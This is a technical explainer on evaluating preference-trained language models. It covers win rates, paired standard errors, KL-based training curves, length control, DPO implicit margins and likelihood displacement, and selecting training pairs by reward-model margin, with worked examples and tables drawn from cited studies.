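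Applying the sigmoid to each difference and averaging gives 47%, the share of comparisons that the trained policy would win with human labelers if the judge were calibrated. This average is a compromise between the other two summaries because it counts a narrow win as little more than half a win and a very large loss as at most one lost comparison. A policy that usually does only slightly better can therefore have a win rate of 80% even though human labelers would prefer it much less often.

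Sometimes researchers estimate the win rate from averages instead of counting. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning* compares policies trained with PPO and their supervised starting models on 200 held-out prompts, and computes the win rate as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{PPO}}^2+\sigma_{\text{SFT}}^2}}\right)$$

where Δ is the difference between the mean scores, the σs are the standard deviations of each model's scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This treats the two models' scores as unrelated, although scores for the same prompt share that prompt's constant. With a gain of 0.5 and standard deviations of 2.0, the formula gives 57%. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.89, and the same normal curve gives 71%. Counting avoids the problem and doesn't need a normal curve.

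A win rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with a form of DPO in which a judge labels new completions that the policy generates throughout training. The paper then used the same judge to measure each policy's win rate over the starting model. With a small reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, win rates often exceeded 90%. With the stronger Skywork reward model, they stayed around 50–60%. The DeBERTa policies were not better, though, and some lost more than ten points of accuracy on standard benchmarks.

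### How much of a gain could be chance

A different set of prompts would have produced a somewhat different gain. Miller gives the standard error, which is the typical size of this error, as the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2$$

If the differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 over 300 prompts, the standard error is about 0.12. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a gain of 0.30 has an interval from about 0.07 to 0.53. Distinguishing a gain of 0.10 from zero with the same spread takes more than 1,500 prompts. Win rates need large samples too. At 300 prompts, a win rate of 55% has an interval of nearly six points each way, which includes 50%.

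Pairing greatly reduces the standard error when a reward model supplies the scores. Suppose each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 4.0 across prompts, mostly because of the prompts' constants. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.33 instead of 0.12. In general, if both policies' scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the gain by 1 − ρ. (For a correlation of 0.5, Miller says pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.) For three or more policies on the same prompts, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which is equivalent to Miller's paired test when there are only two.

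The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but several turns of one conversation, or one question in several languages, are related. Miller treats each group of related prompts as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. It also describes a null test, which compares two sets of samples from the same model. If both sets come from the starting model, the gain should be close to zero and the win rate close to 50%. A clear departure from these values points to a fault in the pipeline.

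*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test contains only some of the questions one could have asked. Averaging over several completions per prompt reduces only the prediction noise. Suppose the variance of 4.0 in the example above consists of 3.0 from sampling completions and 1.0 from real differences between prompts. If the evaluator draws four completions per prompt from each model and averages each set before subtracting, the variance drops to 1.75 and the standard error to 0.08. Using the same number of completions to cover 1,200 prompts, with one per prompt from each model, would lower the standard error to 0.06. Adding prompts is therefore better when more are available, but extra completions still help when they are not.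 Treating the four completions as if they came from four independent prompts would understate the standard error.

In Wang's measurements, prediction noise was usually the larger of the two. For HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, he estimates that an unpaired comparison can detect a difference between two models if it is at least about 11 percentage points, and that pairing and averaging lower this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

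These calculations apply to one trained policy. To show that a training method works, researchers also have to repeat the training with different random seeds, since the order of the data and other chance factors affect the outcome. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used five seeds and subtracted the score before DPO from the score after it within each seed. One of its scores rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. Oh and colleagues had much less stable results when they trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on randomly selected pairs labeled by a safety reward model. Its benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90, because the training collapsed for some seeds, which a single run could have missed.

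A seed that developers used while designing their method is not a fair test of it, because they may have kept a design that happened to suit that seed. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports gains of 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points over a rival method on three new seeds and lists the development seed separately. Pooled scores can also hide differences between seeds. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two runs of the preference-training method KTO. Both scored 14.5% on the longest problems, but on problems with four events one scored 35.0% and the other 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers out of 200. Evaluators should therefore report the policy gain by type of prompt as well as overall.

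### Following a training run

Researchers often score many checkpoints of a run and plot the mean score against the training step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) does this with reward-model scores on validation prompts to compare several PPO set-ups. Such curves look more conclusive than they are because every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so the wobble in a curve reflects only prediction noise, not data noise. In an example from Wang, two training runs start from the same checkpoint, and one run's curve on 500 programming tasks is above the other's at every step. A paired test with one answer per task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

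A thousand training steps at a high learning rate change a policy much more than a thousand at a low one. To compare such runs, researchers plot the score against KL divergence from the starting model instead of the number of training steps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first shift each reward model's scores so that the starting model averages zero. Every curve then starts at zero, and its height at any divergence is the policy's gain in average score over the starting model.

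The horizontal axis is usually the square root of the divergence, because Bai and colleagues found that the score rises roughly linearly with it for much of training. Their explanation is that KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when the two policies are identical, so a small change of size δ raises it in proportion to δ². The starting model is not at a maximum of the reward, so the same change raises the score in proportion to δ. The gain in score is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, and doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence. This holds only for small changes, so a curve that bends away from the line suggests that the policy has moved beyond that range.

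Best-of-*n* fits on the same plot, because one can calculate its divergence without sampling. Gao and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.20 for the best of eight and 1.84 for the best of sixteen, about 0.9 less than the rougher estimate of log *n*. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. They conclude that one should not use KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimized. A policy can move a long way in directions that have nothing to do with the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

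With a generative judge that only picks winners, there is no score to plot. Researchers instead let many checkpoints compete on the same prompts and fit an Elo rating to each, as in chess. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to whole policies instead of single completions and with a different unit:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}$$

Bai and colleagues note that one point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The conversion is exact for a single pair of completions but can mislead for averages. In the five-prompt example, the 80% win rate converts to a lead of 241 Elo points, but the mean score difference of −0.5 converts to a deficit of 87.

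Elo ratings depend on who judged the games. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) follows a policy between training steps 320 and 460. Its rating rose from 1808 to 1972 when the reward model that trained it judged the games, but fell from 803 to 502 when a gold reward model did. On the usual Elo scale, these changes mean that the training reward model would pick the later checkpoint's answer over the earlier one's 72% of the time, and the gold reward model would do so 15% of the time. Levels such as 1808 and 803 are not comparable, because each set of games has its own arbitrary zero. Wang adds that a rating combines a policy's results against all its opponents and so loses whatever is specific to one pairing. A direct comparison between a policy and its starting model is better evidence of whether the policy beats that model than the difference between their ratings.

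### Allowing for length

Many reward models give higher scores to longer answers, and preference training often makes answers longer. Part of a policy's gain in score may therefore come from length. Evaluators should at least report the average length of both models' completions beside their scores.

The evaluator can also match completions by length, keeping only the prompts on which the two answers differ in length by less than, say, 10%, and recomputing the gain. This is easy to understand but discards data, and the remaining prompts may be the ones on which training changed the answers least. Drawing several completions from each model and pairing those closest in length loses fewer prompts, but the pairs no longer represent what the models typically write.

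Regression keeps all the prompts. The evaluator fits

$$d_i = a + b\,\ell_i + \text{error}$$

where *ℓ_i* is the trained policy's length minus the starting model's on prompt *i*. The intercept *a* estimates the gain for answers of equal length. Suppose the policy gain is 0.6, the trained policy writes 100 tokens more on average, and the fitted *b* is 0.004 per token. Length then accounts for 0.4 of the gain, and 0.2 remains. If nearly every answer grew by about the same amount, the data contain few answers of equal length, and the intercept is mostly extrapolation.

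Length control can change which of several policies looks best. *On the Role of Preference Variance* reports ordinary and length-controlled win rates for policies trained on prompts selected by score gap, using reward models of different sizes. Three of these policies had almost the same ordinary win rate, at 39.1%, 38.9% and 38.9%. Their length-controlled win rates were 33.7%, 35.3% and 34.6%, so the policy that ranked first of the three by a small margin ranked last after length control.

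A length-adjusted score can understate an improvement. A longer answer may be longer because it contains a step that the shorter one left out, and length control subtracts that improvement along with the padding. It is therefore best to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted scores. Correcting for length during training does not remove the need to check it afterwards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length penalty to the training objective changed the win rates reached at a given KL divergence, but did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

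### A worked evaluation with two judges

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, studied which pairs of answers are most worth paying people to label. Their method prioritizes pairs where it is still uncertain which answer is better. To test it, they trained small reward models on pairs selected by their method and by five others, and checked which reward models picked better answers.

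The evaluation used 1,000 prompts that did not overlap with the training pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. Every method used the same answers, so none could benefit from a luckier set. Each small reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and two larger public reward models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, then scored the selected answers. Using separate models to select and rate answers avoids the upward bias that arises when one score does both.

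The two judges have different units, so Zhao and Jun compare ratios instead of raw scores:

$$\text{relative improvement} = 100\,\frac{\bar r_{\text{ours}}-\bar r_{\text{base}}}{\bar r_{\text{base}}-\bar r_{\text{rand}}}$$

Relative improvement is a method's lead over a rival method divided by the rival's lead over random choice, where each lead is a difference in the judge's mean scores for the chosen answers. The mean for random choice is the average score of all eight answers, so no random draws are needed. If random choice averages 1.0, the rival 3.0 and the method 3.2, the relative improvement is 10%. The arbitrary constants and the unit of the judge's scores cancel in this ratio, but a small denominator can inflate it. If the rival had averaged only 1.1 and the method still led by 0.2, the relative improvement would have been 200%. Readers therefore also need the rival's own gain over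 random choice.

The new method did better than all five rivals under both judges at each of three labeling budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage was smallest over D-optimal design, a classical statistical method for choosing informative measurements. Zhao and Jun averaged the results over 50 runs with different splits of the training pairs. The test prompts and their answers stayed the same, so the variation between runs does not show how the results might differ on other prompts.

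The language model that wrote the answers also stayed the same. The experiment measures how well a reward model selects from a fixed set of answers, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model would improve a policy trained with it. To apply their design to preference training, one would replace the picks with completions from the trained policies, and the randomly chosen answers with completions from the starting model. The denominator would then be the rival policy's gain over the starting model.

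## The margin that preference training reports about itself

A DPO run logs an implicit margin for its stored pairs, which is computed without a judge and normally grows during training. This margin measures how well the policy fits the preference labels, not the quality of the policy's own answers.

### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution of the penalized objective so that the reward stands alone on the left:

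$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that rescales the policy's probabilities for a prompt so that they add up to one. It is a sum over every possible completion, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any margin. The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The implicit margin of a pair is the chosen completion's implicit reward minus the rejected one's:

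$$\hat m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right]$$

An implicit reward of zero means that the completion is exactly as probable as it was under the starting model, whereas a zero from an external reward model has no such fixed meaning. With a β of 0.1, an implicit reward of 0.7 means that the completion has become about 1,100 times as probable. Zero does not, however, mark the point at which an answer becomes acceptable.

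Before the first update, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every implicit margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. During training, the software logs averages over the pairs it has just processed. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a DPO training library, lists the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected completions, the margin between them, and an accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The library also logs the log-probabilities, and records all these values for held-out pairs if the user supplies some.

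The scale of a logged margin is worth checking. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* shows a sample log with an average chosen reward of 0.0536, an average rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The two rewards differ by 0.0215, about ten times the logged margin. The logged loss of 0.6838 fits the larger number, because the loss can't fall below 0.692 when the average margin is 0.0021. The guide's example run uses a β of 0.1, so the software may have multiplied the margin by β twice. Someone comparing margins across two libraries could mistake such a factor for a real difference between runs.

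### One margin, two policies

Suppose the starting model gives the g poem a log-probability of −60 and the other goldfish poem −55. The table shows two policies that DPO might produce from that model with β = 0.1.

| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −60 | −55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
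| Policy 1 | −44 | −55 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Policy 2 | −64 | −75 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 1.6 |

Both policies have a margin of 1.6 and a loss of 0.18 on this pair. Policy 1 has learned to write the g poem. Policy 2 is about 55 times less likely to write it than the starting model was, and its margin grew only because the other poem's probability fell far more. Since the probabilities of all completions add up to one, other texts must have become more probable under policy 2. The loss has no term for those texts, so they could be better poems about goldfish or nonsense.

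The logged accuracy can be misleading in a similar way. A policy with log-probabilities of −64 for the chosen poem and −62 for the rejected one has an implicit margin of 0.3, so the software counts the pair as correct. Yet the policy is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected poem.

### Likelihood displacement

Policy 2 shows likelihood displacement, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen completions. Hugging Face's documentation treats something close to this as normal, and says that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing the rejected completions rather than by making the chosen ones more likely.

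This can happen because the loss depends only on a difference, so lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount doesn't change it. Such a shift is harmless in an external reward model, because people only compare its scores. But a policy's log-probabilities determine what it writes, so the shift can change every answer even when the loss stays the same.

That explains why displacement is possible, but not why it is common. In one small training step on a pair, the chosen completion's log-probability changes roughly in proportion to

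$$\|g_{\text{chosen}}\|^2-g_{\text{chosen}}\cdot g_{\text{rejected}}$$

where each *g* is the gradient of that completion's log-probability, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it fastest. The first term comes from pushing the chosen completion up. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected one down. If the two texts are alike, their gradients point in similar directions, and the side effect outweighs the direct push whenever the rejected completion's gradient is sufficiently large. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score of this form that uses the network's hidden states, the vectors from which it predicts each next token. A high score marks a pair that is likely to drag its own chosen completion down.

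Razin and colleagues tested the effect on a single prompt with one-token answers, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also cut the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes". They call the first outcome catastrophic and the second benign, but the implicit margin cannot distinguish them.

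Displacement can also undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented this and worked better than adding a supervised loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen completions.

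### When ranking improves and the text collapses

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, followed this process until policies could no longer write. Their main loss scores a completion by its average log-probability per token and ignores the starting model. Their margin is therefore not DPO's implicit margin, but it also depends only on differences between scores. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. On 600 unseen lists, the policy scored the best response highest 99.5% of the time. Yet 96% of its sampled answers were degenerate, nearly all repeating the token "textt", which the starting model had ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary. Fourteen of 17 base models trained with this loss collapsed to a single token or forms of a single word within six times the usual training length.

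Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the network's final hidden states that was nearly the same across positions, prompts, and chosen and rejected responses. In four settings where training had led to collapse, they added this shift to the untrained starting model. It lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but moved the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average. It also made the starting model repeat the same token on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of equal size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed driving policy during generation cut the share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. This is good evidence that the shift caused the collapse and that the ranking loss did little to prevent it.

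Textbook DPO did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. Li and colleagues attribute this to how early each loss's gradient fades. A logistic loss has almost no gradient once the scaled margin reaches about 5. With a per-token average and a β of 0.12, reaching 5 takes an average log-probability gap of 42 per token. DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole completion, about 182 tokens in their data, so with a β of 0.1 it needs a gap of only about 0.3 per token. The per-token loss still collapsed when DPO's starting-model term was added to it, so that term does not explain why DPO remained stable.

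To see how ranking accuracy relates to text quality, Li and colleagues compared 17 Llama-2-7B runs on UltraFeedback. Each policy wrote one answer to each of 300 held-out prompts, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, with at most 256 new tokens. Two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, compared each answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. In the table, "3×" means three times the usual training, and "all weights" means the run updated the whole network instead of a small add-on. SimPO is a published method that also averages over tokens but requires a much smaller gap, about 2.4 per token here. Some runs added a supervised term, and some excluded the shared shift from the loss or penalized it.

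| Training run | Held-out ranking accuracy | Win rate, Skywork | Win rate, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.63 | 68% | 67% |
| DPO, all weights | 0.63 | 66% | 67% |
| Per-token, supervised term | 0.63 | 64% | 64% |
| Per-token, supervised term, shift hidden and penalized | 0.63 | 65% | 66% |
| DPO, 3× | 0.64 | 66% | 65% |
| Per-token, weak supervised term, shift hidden and penalized | 0.66 | 52% | 55% |
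| SimPO | 0.67 | 7% | 3% |
| SimPO, other settings | 0.67 | 8% | 6% |
| Per-token | 0.68 | 25% | 6% |
| Per-token, starting model in the loss | 0.68 | 26% | 7% |
| Per-token, shift hidden | 0.68 | 20% | 23% |
| Per-token, shift hidden and penalized | 0.69 | 17% | 15% |
| Per-token, all weights | 0.70 | 24% | 45% |
| SimPO, all weights | 0.70 | 10% | 6% |
| Per-token, starting model in the loss, 3× | 0.71 | 17% | 3% |
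| SimPO, 3× | 0.73 | 6% | 4% |
| SimPO, all weights, 3× | 0.76 | 7% | 4% |

Runs that ranked held-out responses more accurately tended to produce answers that beat the starting model's less often. The rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.78 under Skywork and −0.79 under ArmoRM. The most accurate run won on only 7% and 4% of prompts, respectively. The dataset's chosen responses beat the starting model's on 96% and 95%, so both judges were able to score good answers higher.

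Most of this correlation comes from the gap between two groups of runs. Six runs have accuracies of 0.66 or lower and win on more than half of the prompts, while the other eleven have higher accuracies and win on fewer than half. Among those eleven, the rounded figures in the table give correlations of about −0.3 for Skywork and −0.2 for ArmoRM. The 17 runs also differ in their loss functions, so the result doesn't mean that a typical DPO run gets worse as its accuracy rises. Li and colleagues caution that their starting models had no instruction tuning, and they use the win rates only to compare runs. The 300 prompts are too few to distinguish the DPO runs from one another.

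A smaller comparison in the same paper is closer to ordinary practice. Li and colleagues used SimPO's official settings to train a public Llama-3-8B model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Ranking accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.67, and the policy beat its starting model on 63% of prompts by Skywork's scores and 65% by ArmoRM's. With three times the training, accuracy rose to 0.75, but the win rates fell to 34% and 33%. No single token dominated the answers and none of them repeated themselves, so a check for repetition would have missed the decline. Because the loss and the data were the same in both runs, this is the clearest sign in the paper that a policy can keep getting better at ranking after its writing has started to get worse. Like most of the paper's results, it rests on one seed.

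Li and colleagues could not have used a fixed margin to decide when to stop training. On the driving lists, accuracy levelled off after 300 to 500 steps, but the margin kept growing to three or four times its value at that point. A single token began to take over at margins of 13 to 27 for one base model and 44 to 59 for another.

### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar text

Some developers use a DPO-trained policy as a reward model, for instance to label new pairs for another round of training. In principle, this loses no expressive power, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an implicit counterpart that makes the same Bradley-Terry predictions. The proof does not guarantee that training will find a good implicit reward function.

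In an early comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model, which has a separate scoring layer, was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, practically a tie. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate more than 90% of the time. Across five such shifts in dataset, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

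The difference carried over into training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on new pairs, labeled by either the explicit or the implicit reward model, and measured how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4's after correcting for length. This win rate rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.13% with the implicit model's.

Later work found more mixed results and a likely cause. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six small language models. The table gives their average accuracies.

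| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so unfamiliar subjects don't explain their weakness. Razin and colleagues argue that these models depend too much on exact wording. With the hidden states held fixed, a training step on a pair raises an explicit model's score for any text whose hidden state resembles the chosen completion's more than the rejected one's. For an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the texts use the same tokens. A step that raises the chosen completion's score can lower the score of a paraphrase, because the two use different words in the same places.

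In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that express agreement and four that express disagreement, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, meaning they almost always preferred disagreement.

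Razin and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to generate good answers as well as recognize them. They used the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never generated a valid route. They also proved that an implicit reward model can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while the chance of generating a right answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a β of 0.1 and a margin of 1, that limit is about 22,000. If the starting model found a right answer once in a quadrillion samples, the trained policy could still find one only once in about 45 billion. High accuracy on stored pairs is therefore no evidence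 that a policy can generate the answers it ranks first.

### Reading the two margins together

The implicit margin is worth logging because it takes almost no extra compute (DPO needs the same log-probabilities for its loss) and reveals faults within minutes. A margin that stays at zero suggests that the learning rate is too low or that the weights are not updating. A margin clearly different from zero before the first update suggests that the reference in the loss is not the starting model. If the margin grows on the training pairs but not on held-out ones, the policy is memorizing. If the implicit reward of the chosen completions keeps falling below zero, displacement is under way.

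If a script has swapped the chosen and rejected columns, DPO fits the wrong preferences, but the training margin still grows as smoothly as with correct labels. Scoring the pairs with an external reward model before training would reveal the mistake, because most of the "chosen" completions would score below the "rejected" ones.

The most serious warning is a policy gain that stalls or turns negative while the held-out implicit margin is still rising. Developers should then read the answers and go back to earlier checkpoints, as the longer SimPO run would have required. Falling chosen rewards are less alarming when the policy gain is clear, and may be benign displacement. A large policy gain with an implicit margin near zero is also suspicious, because the policy has learned little from the pairs. The gain may instead come from a change in sampling settings or answer length.

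As with two external judges, a difference in size between the two margins is not a warning sign. A disagreement on a single pair isn't one either, because implicit rewards depend strongly on wording. It matters more that the prompts used to compute the policy gain include the kind that the preference pairs were about. If the prompts were all everyday questions, a policy could show a healthy gain while refusing fewer and fewer unsafe requests.

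## Choosing training pairs by their score margin

Developers often use a reward model's scores to choose pairs for DPO training, either by building new pairs from the policy's own samples or by filtering existing ones. Either way, the policy can learn the reward model's preferences even though that model never runs during training.

### Best against worst

The usual method needs prompts but no labels. The policy writes several completions for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring completion becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work that found five samples per prompt are enough for large gains. If five poems about goldfish scored −0.4, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6, the first and last would form a pair with an external margin of 2.0, and the other three would be dropped.

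The top-scoring completion is often not the best one. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the strongest model picked the best of four candidates only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Drawing more samples per prompt widens the margin but does not reliably improve the trained policy. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of samples from 5 to 200, and the trained policies mostly stagnated or got worse. They scored the samples with ArmoRM and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares a policy's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4's own. To find better pairs, they took seven positions from each prompt's 200 scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained each of four starting models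 on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, which gave 84 policies.

Pairing a completion that scored two standard deviations above the mean with one that scored two standard deviations below it worked best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual recipe. Pairing completions two and one standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%. In a comparison of six kinds of pair, pairing the highest-scoring completion with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. To remedy this, they take the chosen completion from all the samples and the rejected one from a random five. With 400 samples, this raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%.

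A wide margin also tends to come with a better chosen completion, so an improvement attributed to the margin may be due to the better completion. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using scores from a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Raising the chosen completions' average score from −5.15 to −2.98 while keeping the margin near 3.5 increased the length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. Widening the margin from 1.92 to 3.54 by replacing the rejected completions, with the chosen ones unchanged, increased it only from 31.6% to 33.0%.

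### How the reward model's ranking reaches the policy

Pan and colleagues also derived the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of the chosen and rejected completions. Taking logs shows that the implicit reward equals log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant for each prompt, so the way the pairs are chosen determines the implicit reward.

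Suppose the chosen completion is the best of *n* samples from the starting model and the rejected one is the worst of *n* others. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of the starting model's completions that score below *y*. The chance that *y* wins its group is proportional to its original probability times *F*(*y*)ⁿ⁻¹, and the chance that it comes last is proportional to its original probability times (1 − *F*(*y*))ⁿ⁻¹. The implicit reward is therefore

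$$\hat r(x,y)=(n-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)}+\text{constant}$$

With five samples, a completion that outscores 90% of the starting model's output gets an implicit reward 8.8 higher than a median one. The formula depends on the reward model's ranking of completions but not on the units of its scores. It assumes that the chosen and rejected completions are independent, but they aren't when both come from the same five samples. In that case the labels never contradict the scores, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by separating the completions further in the same order. Actual training stops long before either limit.

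### Which existing pairs to keep

Developers can also apply a reward model to a finished dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets, the rejected completion scores at least as high as the chosen one, and recommends removing such pairs. Some of them have wrong labels, but in others the reward model may be wrong. Developers can instead keep every pair and change the loss. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a loss that requires a larger gap between the chosen and rejected completions when the preference is stronger, which it determines by comparing one pair with another.

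The argument for choosing pairs with large external margins is that their labels are cleaner. If the reward model is calibrated, about 45% of people would reverse the label on a pair with a margin of 0.2, compared with 2% for a margin of 4.

The argument for choosing pairs with small implicit margins is that the policy can still learn from them. DPO scales each pair's gradient in proportion to σ(−*m̂*), where *m̂* is the implicit margin, and this factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.018 at a margin of 4. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that external scores treat a pair's value as a property of the data and ignore the model being trained. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) adds that external reward models perform worse when the text changes, while the implicit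 reward stays tied to the policy. But this tie does not make the implicit reward accurate, and Lin and colleagues found implicit rewards less reliable than external ones on unfamiliar datasets.

### Alignment potential

The two rules conflict whenever both margins are large or both are small. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combined them by subtraction:

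$$M_{AP}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big|$$

A pair's alignment potential is its external margin minus its implicit margin. The two margins are equal in the ideal solution of the penalized objective, so the difference measures how far the implicit margin still is from its target. A pair with an external margin of 6.9 and an implicit margin of 0.5 would have an alignment potential of 6.4 and stay in the dataset.

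The table shows three real pairs from Huang and colleagues, with the external scores rescaled to match the implicit ones. The first prompt asks whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same, and the second proposes a game of taking turns writing sentences. The third asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and tells the model to reply "No answer" if a film's plot summary doesn't say. The last column applies a rule from *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), which multiplies the quality gap by σ(−*m̂*). We use the external margin as the quality gap.

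| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | Difference with signs | Alignment potential | Gap × σ(−*m̂*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabasco | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Sentence game | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| Zulu soldiers | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |

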